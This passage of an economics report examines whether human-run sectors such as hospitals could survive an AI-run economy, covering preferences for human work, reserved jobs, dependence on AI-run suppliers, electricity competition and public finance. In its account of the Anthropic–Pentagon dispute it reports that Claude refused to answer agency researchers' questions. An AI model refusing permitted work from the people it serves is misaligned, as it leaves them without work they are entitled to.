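Imas replies that factories replaced craftsmen when most households were too poor to refuse cheaper shirts and chairs. Once the basics cost almost nothing, he expects people to return to goods made by humans. He also says that he and Trammell are answering different questions, since he asks where spending goes as ordinary goods get cheap and Trammell asks what happens to labor's share in the long run. Trammell responded in the comments that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages and still spend roughly zero percent of our money on human performers.

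Trammell seems to have the better argument about performers. Nursing, teaching and haircuts are different because people still do much of the work, which he attributes to the lack of any machine that could do it. If he is right, we can't infer from the history of those jobs whether people would have chosen a human over an equally good machine.

Human services also take up time. To show why that matters, Trammell changes the utility function to

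u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-provided services, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Each unit of time is worth 1 with a human and N(1 − e^−K) with machines. Once time with machines is worth more than 1, people choose no human services, even free ones. In Trammell's example, a rider who prefers a driverless Waymo wouldn't take an Uber with a human driver even if the ride were free. The objection is weaker for services that need little of the customer's attention, such as surgery under anesthetic. The patient loses no time by having a human surgeon, though she also benefits very little from the surgeon being human.

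Trammell suggests the money might instead go to minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented goods, which could stay scarce just as human work does. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

Contests such as arms races could also absorb unlimited spending. A country cares about its military strength relative to its rivals', so doubling every country's weapons doesn't satisfy any of them. If a weapon's value depends on the country's share of all weapons, doubling the total number halves the price of each one, and the fraction of spending that goes to weapons stays constant. If the biggest spender almost always wins, that fraction can keep rising.

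Some people may also want things they can never have enough of. Trammell imagines a utilitarian who spends her capital on creating happy artificial minds and values each new one as much as the last. She could have the same effect on capital's share as the very patient owners in the previous section.

Trammell describes these arguments as "of varying rigor". He grants that people may always prefer watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen to any artificial entertainment, but concludes that preferences for human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall in labor's share without reversing it. That outcome seems more likely, since Imas's case depends on people continuing to pay extra for human work even when they can buy goods that nobody has invented yet.

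### Nostalgic jobs

A society could also reserve some jobs for people, regardless of what individual customers would pay for. Korinek and Suh (2024) call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, quotes their conclusion that a sufficient number of these jobs may keep labor scarce enough for wages to continue growing, even when machines could do everything. In exchange, society gives up a growing fraction of output.

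How many reserved jobs are enough depends on how many people need work. If there are too few, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they can earn no more for it than a machine costs. They also compete for the reserved jobs, which lowers wages there too.

The task model of Aghion and colleagues from the previous section gives a rough idea of the numbers. If we count as one machine whatever capital can replace one worker, wages stay above the cost of a machine when

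reserved fraction of tasks > workers / (workers + machines)

With nine machines for every worker, people would have to keep more than 10% of all tasks. With 99 machines per worker, just over 1% would be enough. Reserving only the work of priests and judges would fall far short at first, but the threshold drops as the number of machines per worker grows. The calculation gives every task equal weight in production, so it assumes that demand for the reserved work keeps up with demand for everything else. If Trammell is right about new machine-made goods, demand for the reserved work will fall behind, and the reserved fraction will shrink even if no one repeals a rule.

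Nottingham dislikes giving up growth to raise pay for people who already hold these jobs, and adds that high wages give employers a reason to automate. Public support for reserving certain jobs would have to withstand both objections for as long as the arrangement lasted.

### What people say and what they pay

People generally say they prefer human-made work. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made equivalents. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which researchers showed people the same work with different labels. People who thought a painting was AI-made liked it less and rated it lower for beauty, profundity and worth. Labels had similar effects on ratings of music and on how credible people found news headlines.

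These studies isolate the effect of the label because the work itself doesn't change. But participants give up nothing when they rate a painting lower, while a human-run sector needs customers who will accept a higher price or a worse product.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with money in *Creative destruction*. In three studies with 1,025 participants, some people designed simple computer games and others decided what to pay for them. The designers were 296 ordinary participants and 180 people with creative jobs, such as game developers and graphic designers. Each designer sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent and tried out the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent without testing anything.

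Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a basic version. A random price then determined whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate their maximum. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. In a later study with 549 new buyers, the AI's games also beat those of the professionals, though by less. Both groups of designers had expected their games to beat the AI's.

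The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and didn't tell others. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a statistically insignificant difference. If people intrinsically preferred human work, knowing should have narrowed the lead. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of the games.

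The result seems to contradict Imas's finding on art prints, but differences between the experiments might explain this. An AI agent wrote the code for every game, so buyers were never offered a purely human product. Imas thinks AI involvement by itself makes a work seem less unique, and *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued AI-labeled art less even when the AI had only assisted a human. The games were also easy to copy, and their designers were strangers to the buyers. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between producers and customers might create a stronger preference for human work. They expect their results to apply to creative work with many mid-level jobs and are less sure about markets dominated by stars.

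The experiment is stronger evidence against the value of a "human-made" label on games or illustrations than against a preference for a nurse the patient knows. It still poses a problem for human-run sectors that rely on AI tools. If people pay more only for work done with very little AI, protected organizations that want the higher price would have to give up most of the tools that could keep their costs down.

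Buyers also have to believe a label that says work is human-made. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who hadn't seen labels guessed that the AI's games had a 59.3% chance of being human-designed, compared with 58.2% for the human designers' games. A Columbia Business School article on a set of art experiments similarly reports that participants generally couldn't tell human-made images from AI-made ones, even when they felt strongly that they could. Any premium for human work would therefore give sellers of AI-made work a reason to pass it off as human-made. Imas expects there to be jobs for "provenance certifiers". People who deal with customers in person have less need for certification.

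### Which occupations people would keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate doubts about quality from objections in principle. Their 2025 survey, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, covered 940 occupations and 2,357 US adults. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than humans at lower cost.

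Participants supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of the time and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. So for many jobs, public resistance comes from doubts about performance and will probably fade as AI improves. Only 12% of occupations remained off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. The public still opposed automating the remaining 30% or so, but not as a matter of firm principle. Those jobs look like the least certain part of any shield based on public feeling.

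*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the same survey, lists some scores on a seven-point scale of moral repugnance. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. Administrative law judges and similar hearing officers scored 5.62, and athletes 5.52. File clerks scored 2.17.

The 12% is a share of occupations, so it doesn't measure how many people work in them or how much they earn. Participants also didn't have to pay for the human work they said they preferred. A parent who finds AI childcare repugnant may feel differently if a human nursery costs ten times as much. The survey matters more when the shield is a law, because it is better evidence of what people might vote for than of what they would buy. Voters can reserve a job for humans without any of them having to choose the more expensive option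 at the till.

Of those five high-scoring groups, only the judges and hearing officers make decisions that bind other institutions, such as rulings on disputes between citizens and government agencies. If society followed the preferences of Friis and Riley's participants, people would keep much of the work of caring for and comforting others, but less of the power to direct society.

### Human decisions and human presence

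People's resistance to machine decisions also seems to depend on the kind of decision. *Beauty Is Human* reviews research in which people resist algorithms for tasks they consider subjective and welcome algorithmic advice in some other areas, but quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier evidence that people can even prefer an algorithm's recommendations to a human's when their choices are real rather than hypothetical.

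Doctors, judges and officials make both kinds of decision. A doctor's choice of antibiotic can be right or wrong, and patients will probably stop insisting on a doctor's judgment once AI systems are visibly more reliable. Whether to continue painful treatment near the end of life depends on what the patient values, so a better success rate wouldn't settle it. For an official, calculating a pension is like choosing an antibiotic. Deciding whether to excuse a late application calls for mercy, and people may want that to come from a person. Restrepo's example of parents with a sick child is mostly about the first kind of decision, where he is probably right.

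Even a strong and lasting preference for human contact wouldn't necessarily keep humans making the decisions. Imas told Patel that a doctor's job could belong to the relational sector if the doctor only delivered the diagnosis and supported the patient while AI did everything else, provided that patients would pay more for a human in that role. The doctor would earn an income and the patient would get some comfort, but the AI system would decide what was wrong and probably how to treat it. Doctors might welcome much of this change. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey of workers' views on 844 tasks, found that workers supported automating some of their own tasks, partly to free time for more valuable work.

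A court could divide the work in the same way, with an AI system writing the ruling and a human judge listening to both sides and reading the ruling out. That might satisfy litigants who want a person to hear them. People who want a human to decide the case would be satisfied only if the judge could reach a different conclusion from the AI system, and sometimes did.

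## Dependence on AI-run suppliers, energy and infrastructure

A doctor who is free to overrule an AI system still needs drugs to prescribe and electricity for the scanner. A human-staffed hospital buys nearly everything it uses from other organizations, and in an economy where AI does most of the work, AI systems would run most of those organizations.

### Human-run at the last step

In a human-run hospital, people may control only the direct care of patients. A nurse gives the injection, but an AI-run firm may have designed the drug, operated the factory and scheduled the delivery. AI systems may write and maintain the patient-records software, perhaps on a supplier's servers, and balance the grid that powers the building. An AI-run insurer may set the price of malpractice cover, which affects which procedures the hospital can afford to offer.

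The protections that keep a hospital human-run are unlikely to extend to its suppliers. Trammell points out in an essay for Forethought that machines will make machines unless people strongly prefer human inputs deep in the supply chain. Patients may pay extra for a human nurse, but few will ask whether a person bottled the saline. Likewise, a law that reserves diagnosis for doctors doesn't require that people make the syringes.

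Statistics on the hospital alone would miss this change. Suppose that out of every $100 it receives, the hospital pays $55 to its staff, $5 to the owners of its buildings and equipment, and $40 to suppliers. Labor gets 92% of the $60 that stays in the hospital. To count labor along the whole chain, we add the part of the suppliers' $40 that ends up as wages, either at the suppliers or at the firms they buy from:

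labor's share of the whole chain = own wages + (payments to suppliers × labor's share of the suppliers' chain)

If labor gets 60% of the suppliers' chain, its share of the whole chain is 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 79%. If AI takes over all the work in the suppliers' chain, labor's share of the whole chain drops to 55%, while its share within the hospital stays at 92%.

Samuels and Senel (2026), in *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, make this kind of calculation for all US industries at once. They work out how much each industry must produce, directly or for other industries, to supply a given set of final purchases. They then multiply that output by the fraction paid to each of two kinds of labor and five kinds of capital. In their data, which cover 1997 to 2023, workers along the US supply chain received on average about 56% of what governments spent on goods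 and services, and about 48% of what consumers spent. The method can't divide the value of imports between labor and capital, so it doesn't show who or what made an imported drug.

Samuels and Senel also find that hospital services need a larger share of software than the hospital industry's own use suggests, because suppliers use software too. Computers are a useful test of how far automation has already gone. Trammell told Patel that the 50% capital share for US computers and electronics covers the whole supply chain and has been very stable, but he didn't name a source. In 2000 the industry itself paid about 33% of the value of its output to labor, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025), and 16% to capital, according to a companion series from the bureau. The other half went to suppliers, so these figures don't show how the whole chain's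 income was split between labor and capital.

Computer makers still depend on many people, so a hospital that buys a computer today depends on those people too. In an AI-run economy, they would no longer be in the supply chain. Shares of payments show who earns money from that chain, but not who could stop the hospital from operating. A hospital may spend 1% of its budget on software and be unable to admit patients without it.

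### What a supplier could demand

Elliott and Jackson (2023), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model what happens when an input fails. In the long run, the damage depends on what the input costs, because buyers have time to adjust. In the short run, it depends on the value of all the final goods that need the input somewhere in their supply chains, which can be far larger. In the recent chip shortage, a lack of components that normally cost a few cents each stalled production of many other goods.

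The gap between short-run and long-run damage gives a supplier bargaining power. Economists use the term "hold-up" for a situation where one side has committed itself to a relationship and the other side takes advantage of this to demand better terms. For example, a hospital that has trained thousands of staff on one records system can't leave quickly, and the supplier knows it. The hospital's loss from a cut-off is roughly

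D × (T − S) + C

where D is the loss per day without the input, T is the number of days needed to get a replacement working, S is the number of days the hospital can manage on stocks or backups, and C is the one-off cost of switching. If S is greater than T, only C remains.

Suppose a hospital would lose $2 million a day without its records system, has no backup, and would need 180 days and $50 million to switch to a replacement. Losing the system would therefore cost $410 million, so the hospital would be better off accepting any demand from the supplier below that amount, even if the software normally costs $10 million a year. If the hospital loses its saline supplier, it may have 60 days of stock and need only 30 days to find another maker, so the saline supplier can't demand much.

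| Input | When a cut-off starts to hurt | What could soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or when backup generators run out of fuel | A utility's legal duty to serve; the hospital's own generation |
| Software on a supplier's servers | At once | A copy on the hospital's own machines; staff who can work without it |
| Drugs | When stocks run out | A second maker; a public stockpile |
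| Deliveries | Within days, for goods that don't keep | Other carriers |
| Insurance | When the policy ends | A government that covers the risk itself |

A supplier that cuts off a customer also loses sales. In the growth example from earlier in the report, AI-run output grew 38-fold in 20 years while human-run output grew by about half. A hospital system that started out as 10% of a supplier's sales would end up as 0.4% if its orders grew at the human-run rate and the supplier's total sales grew at the AI-run rate. Cutting off the hospital system would then barely reduce the supplier's sales, even though the hospital system would need the supplier as much as before.

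A supplier might discontinue an infusion pump that only hospitals buy because the factory could earn more by making something else. This could hurt a hospital even if nobody threatened it. The hospital could offer to pay more, but the supplier would not have made a demand that it could accept or reject. Kulveit and colleagues fear that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need, and this is one way that could happen.

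### When dependence becomes control

A supplier has the most power over a hospital when the hospital has few other suppliers to turn to, no stocks and no working substitute. Counting companies can overstate the hospital's options. If three software firms all build their products on the same AI model, the hospital effectively has one supplier.

Even a supplier in this position may only want more money. A higher price strains the hospital's budget, but the staff still decide how to treat patients. The supplier gains control over those decisions if it makes service depend on them, for example by prohibiting certain treatments in its terms of use.

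A hospital that can choose among many independent suppliers can refuse one supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. A regulated utility may be the only supplier, but it has little control over the hospital if the law makes it serve every customer at published prices. This protection depends on how effective the regulator is. A national government can often legally order a supplier to continue or punish it for stopping, which an individual hospital can't do.

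The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offenses, saw in 2025 how a government can affect a supplier relationship. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but a statement about the court as a whole doesn't settle what happened to Khan's account. In October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

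If the pressure came from US sanctions, buying from several American companies wouldn't have protected the court, because they would all have been subject to the same law. So a hospital that wants independent suppliers has to consider which governments can give those suppliers orders.

### A dispute that the public buyer won

The AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, but the two later failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. A private supplier was therefore trying to restrict what a public institution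 did with its product.

On March 3, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from his department's supply chain under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August, a federal court in California found one of them unlawful and an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one.

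Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the other law covers "any person" who might manipulate it. The appeals court also concluded that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term had prompted the second decision, and saw no link to the company's public advocacy. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

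The majority relied partly on two incidents, according to Steptoe. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out an operation the department might carry out. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. A hospital would depend in the same way on whoever trained its diagnostic model. Even if the supplier never changed the model after delivery, the original training would affect what the model recommended and refused to do.

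The court ruled for the department, though Anthropic has challenged the ruling. But the department had advantages that a hospital would lack. It could use a national-security law, and the court deferred to it where that law was ambiguous. It could also give itself almost seven months after Hegseth's decision, until September 30, to end all its Anthropic-related activities. Even after excluding Anthropic, the department will still depend on other AI companies for models.

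The dispute also affected organizations that had no part in it. The department asked some of its contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to check even for indirect uses. A hospital with such a contract might have to replace a working system because the department and Anthropic disagreed about weapons.

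### Competition for electricity and land

AI-run firms need some of the same land and energy as a hospital, and Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to shift both to AI systems if those systems use them more efficiently. A grid that sold only to the highest bidder would send a hospital ward's power to AI-run firms if they paid more for it.

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total. But their effect on prices can be much larger where many of them connect to the same grid. PJM, which operates the largest US grid, runs auctions that pay power plants to be available when needed. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data-center demand accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one year's auction. Other customers pay part of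 that through their bills.

A hospital can survive higher prices if someone covers them. If electricity takes up 2% of its budget, a doubling of the price adds 2% to its costs and a tenfold increase adds 18%. Land may be a harder problem, because nobody can make more of it in the middle of a city. A hospital that owns its site avoids rising rent, but its nurses might not, and it would then have to pay them more.

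In Texas, the government has intervened directly. By July 2026, large electricity users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of demand to the state's main grid, about 90% of it for data centers, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The grid's record peak demand, set that month, was 91 gigawatts. The queue probably overstates what developers will build, because they can apply for similar projects in several places. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and the state's utility regulator to audit every data center in the queue, and he paused new grid approvals in the meantime.

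KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause didn't apply to data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, or those that generated their own power and didn't need the grid. The last exemption shows a limit of this kind of control, because a pause on connections doesn't affect a company that doesn't need one.

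Texas could also reach such companies through the air-pollution permits that gas generators need. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to pause those permits for data centers too. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October two watchdog groups noticed some permits were still going through. The agency said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review.

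On November 3, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits later that month, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, though ERCOT hadn't yet published its findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a Politico report that SpaceX had received an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data center.

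ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present it to the utility regulator on December 17. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had responded by early December. But only six of more than 400 had indicated they were open to publishing their individual answers. State lawmakers had filed several bills to restrict data centers, and Hinojosa still planned a moratorium.

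So elected officials were able to delay some very well-funded projects, at least for a few months. That is easier with data centers than with software, because data centers need physical sites and local permits. But a temporary pause doesn't guarantee the hospital any electricity. Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 is closer to what the hospital needs. When the grid has too little power and must disconnect customers, the law requires transmission companies to reduce supply to non-critical large users that connected after 2025. Under a rule like this, a data center can't keep its power in an emergency simply by outbidding a hospital, though the hospital may still face higher prices the rest of the time.

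### What more independence would cost

The hospital can reduce a supplier's power by increasing S, the time it can manage alone, or by reducing T, the time it needs to find a replacement. For AI software, it could use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't withdraw the hospital's copy, or change it without the hospital's agreement. But the hospital has to pay for machines, electricity and maintenance staff, and it still depends on the developer for new versions. A model that nobody updates will fall behind those that AI-run clinics use.

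The hospital gains little if the model runs in a data center whose owner can shut the hospital out. Governments could build public computing capacity for hospitals and other services. The $24 billion SpaceX project shows roughly what a very large site costs, though a hospital system would need far less. If it needed 1% of that capacity at 1% of the price, the site would cost $240 million, or $48 million a year over a five-year life, before staff and electricity.

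In the earlier example, a cut-off cost the hospital system $410 million. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the expected loss is $8.2 million a year, too little to justify building its own site even if the site prevented the whole loss. Six such systems could share a site if they rarely needed it at the same time, and their combined expected loss of $49.2 million a year would be slightly more than the site's $48 million cost. The hospitals would then depend on the government that owned the site, and the government would need money for it, perhaps from taxes on AI-run firms.

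A public data center would still need chips from AI-run factories, but if those factories stopped selling to it, its existing machines would keep working for some time. In Elliott and Jackson's terms, this delay would reduce the damage to the hospital from the short-run level toward the smaller long-run level. The delay wouldn't help much if no other chip factory existed and the government couldn't build one before the machines wore out.

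Generating its own electricity would give the hospital similar protection. Diesel generators can cover a short outage but need fuel deliveries in a long one. Solar panels and batteries don't need fuel, but they need space and eventually replacement parts. The hospital would also have to pay for equipment it might rarely use at full capacity. If data centers respond to grid limits by generating their own power, hospitals will have to compete with them for turbines, panels and batteries.

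## Who pays for the sector, and whether governments would keep paying

A government that runs hospitals, or builds a data center for them, needs money every year. Much of it now comes from taxes on wages in the rest of the economy, and AI would shrink those wages.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Human-run hospitals and schools cost 20, and the rest of the economy pays out 60 in wages and 20 in profits. A one-third tax on those wages covers the hospitals and schools. AI then takes over most of the other work. Output rises to 400, but wages outside the hospitals and schools fall to 20, so the same tax raises only 6.7.

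| | At the start | Later, if the sector still costs 20 | Later, if it still gets 20% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of the sector | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Wages elsewhere | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Profits | 20 | 360 | 300 |
| Raised by the wage tax | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Still needed from profits | 0 | 13.3 | 73.3 |
| Tax rate on profits | 0% | 3.7% | 24% |

If the budget stays at 20, the sector takes 5% of output instead of 20%, and a small tax on profits covers the shortfall, so the country can easily afford its nurses. But two thirds of their funding now comes from AI profits, which contributed nothing before. If those profits fell by 30% in a bad year and the tax rate stayed the same, the sector would lose a fifth of its budget. The nurses also pay income tax, but that only returns some of the government's own money.

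The one-third rate is roughly realistic. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), taxes take about a third of the cost of employing a worker. When an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax much less.

### The rentier-state argument

Rentier states are existing examples of governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and subsidies, and people who pay little tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a state can buy the loyalty of the people it does need, such as the army and the social elite. They expect that if AI profits replaced wages as the tax base, a state would lose less by ignoring its voters or rolling back civil liberties.

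*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this argument to jobs that people want humans to do. Drago and Laine accept that parents will probably keep wanting human teachers, but they argue that somebody has to fund the schools, and governments do so partly because educated workers pay more tax later. Once the tax comes from AI firms, governments lose that reason. They think relying on AI revenue will be worse than relying on oil, because oil eventually runs out, which gives governments some reason to develop other industries and their workers.

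But governments also spend a lot on people who will never repay it. Public pensions cost rich democracies around 8% of GDP, and spending on nursing homes doesn't produce future taxpayers. Retirees vote, and younger voters expect to be old one day. So Drago and Laine's argument needs evidence that governments with another source of money treat their people worse.

### What oil did to governments

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with resource wealth may use low taxes and patronage to weaken demands for democracy. They may also spend the money on security forces. Finally, oil-based growth may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

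But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, some of which might explain the pattern. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore used data going back to 1800 to track how each country changed as its resource income changed. This removes the influence of a country's permanent features, such as its geography. They found no general tendency for resources to hold democracy back. They also followed 53 resource-reliant states individually and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically from their resources.

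Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil made no clear difference before the 1970s, but since about 1980 it has strongly inhibited democratization. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers, the gap was fivefold. They also point out that the 53 case histories had no comparison group. Most of those states became somewhat more democratic, but states without oil democratized much more.

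They attribute the change to governments beginning to receive the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. This seems to me the part of the dispute most relevant to AI.

A government that collects enough from AI firms to fund its hospitals would be in the same position as the oil states after 1980. If it can't tax those firms, it avoids this problem but may be unable to fund the hospitals at all.

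The findings are mostly about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, not democracies that decayed. Ross's later review, *What have we learned about the resource curse?* (2014), likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies if oil is a good guide to AI, but it may not be, because even an oil state needs people to run its offices and police its streets.

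Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. They argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. On this account, Omanis got hospitals because they could endanger the regime, and their taxes mattered little. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

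### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the usual counterexample to the rentier-state argument. It has had oil income for half a century, is still a stable democracy, and has an unusually large public workforce. But it was a democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. It also still taxes its workers heavily, and oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue. So Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large outside income while the government still needs its people, but not what would happen once it no longer needed them.

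Alaska comes closer, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and for decades relied mainly on oil. It pays every resident a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. Alaskans kept their elections, though the US Constitution also protected them and they received a good deal of federal money.

Alaska's experience with public services is less reassuring. Governor Mike Dunleavy won office in 2018 after promising larger dividends. In 2019 he vetoed about $130 million of funding for the University of Alaska, around 41% of its state support. After protests he settled for cuts of $70 million over three years. The episode shows that cash payments to citizens can compete with human-run services for the same money. Voters in an AI-run economy might have to choose between larger payments and more teachers, and many would need the money.

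### Moving the burden onto the state

Redistribution could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it shifts the burden onto the state. AI would be weakening people's influence over the state at the same time, so redistribution would make people rely more on the state as it became less reliable.

They think more democracy could move the burden again, this time onto culture. A referendum on hospital funding protects hospitals only as long as voters want to protect them, and by then AI systems may produce much of what voters read and watch.

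Even so, people without wages would be worse off without redistribution. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suggests also asking which jobs humanity should keep because of the power they carry, such as those in politics and infrastructure. A government that chose jobs this way might fund quite different ones from a government trying to maximize employment.

### Taxing an economy without much labor

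Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out which taxes a government should use as labor loses importance. They show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, labor tax revenue approaches zero as a share of output, however high the government sets the tax rate.

While people still consume most of what the economy produces, they recommend taxing consumption. People pay for what they buy out of wages, profits or existing wealth, and a consumption tax at a constant rate reaches all of these without discouraging saving. In the example, if people consumed 200 of the 400 units, a tax of about 7% would raise the missing 13.3. Consumption taxes usually fall hardest on poorer people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that such a tax still reduces inequality if the proceeds fund a universal basic income, but increases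 it if they fund capital investment or AI subsidies. Free hospital care for everyone would presumably work more like the basic income.

The consumption tax fails if AI systems use a growing part of output for their own purposes. If people consumed only 50 of the 400 units, the rate would have to be 27%. Korinek and Lockwood say governments would then need to tax AI capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow and so less to take later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If that capital earned 20% a year, the state would take a fifth of the earnings and the rest could accumulate. The AI-run sector would keep growing quickly, and human-run services could grow with it if the government spent the revenue on them.

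This analysis covers what a government acting for its people should do, but not why a government that no longer needed those people would do it. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.) Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, offers some grounds for optimism. Governments responded to past economic shifts with the welfare state, the income tax and the value-added tax, though sometimes late. But those governments still needed healthy workers and willing soldiers, so the precedents don't settle whether governments without that need would respond the same way.

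### Why support might not last

Most governments set their budgets yearly, so opponents of a human-run sector get a new chance each year to cut its funding. They need to win only once to close a nursing school, and reopening it would take years.

AI firms would have a reason to oppose the taxes, and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. The network opposes strict AI regulation and isn't particularly concerned with hospital budgets, but it could spend the same money fighting a tax. The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Workers can also raise money. A union with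 three million members could match Leading the Future's initial commitments by collecting about $35 from each.

Rivalry between countries may be harder to overcome. If 80% of the AI profits in the example went to firms abroad that the government couldn't tax, only 72 of the 360 units would remain taxable. The government would then need a tax of about 18% to fill the gap of 13.3 units. If it had promised the sector 20% of output, it would need 73.3 units from a base of 60, which even a 100% tax couldn't raise. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports the related objection that taxing AI use at domestic providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones.

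More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which should limit how far countries compete by cutting corporate taxes. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from its main parts, and many of the largest AI firms are American.

### Why farmers kept their subsidies

Farming suggests that a shrinking sector can gain political support. Kym Anderson and Yujiro Hayami, in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Protection* (1986), studied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan alongside other industrial countries. Poor countries tended to tax their farmers but began to protect them as the countries industrialized and farming shrank.

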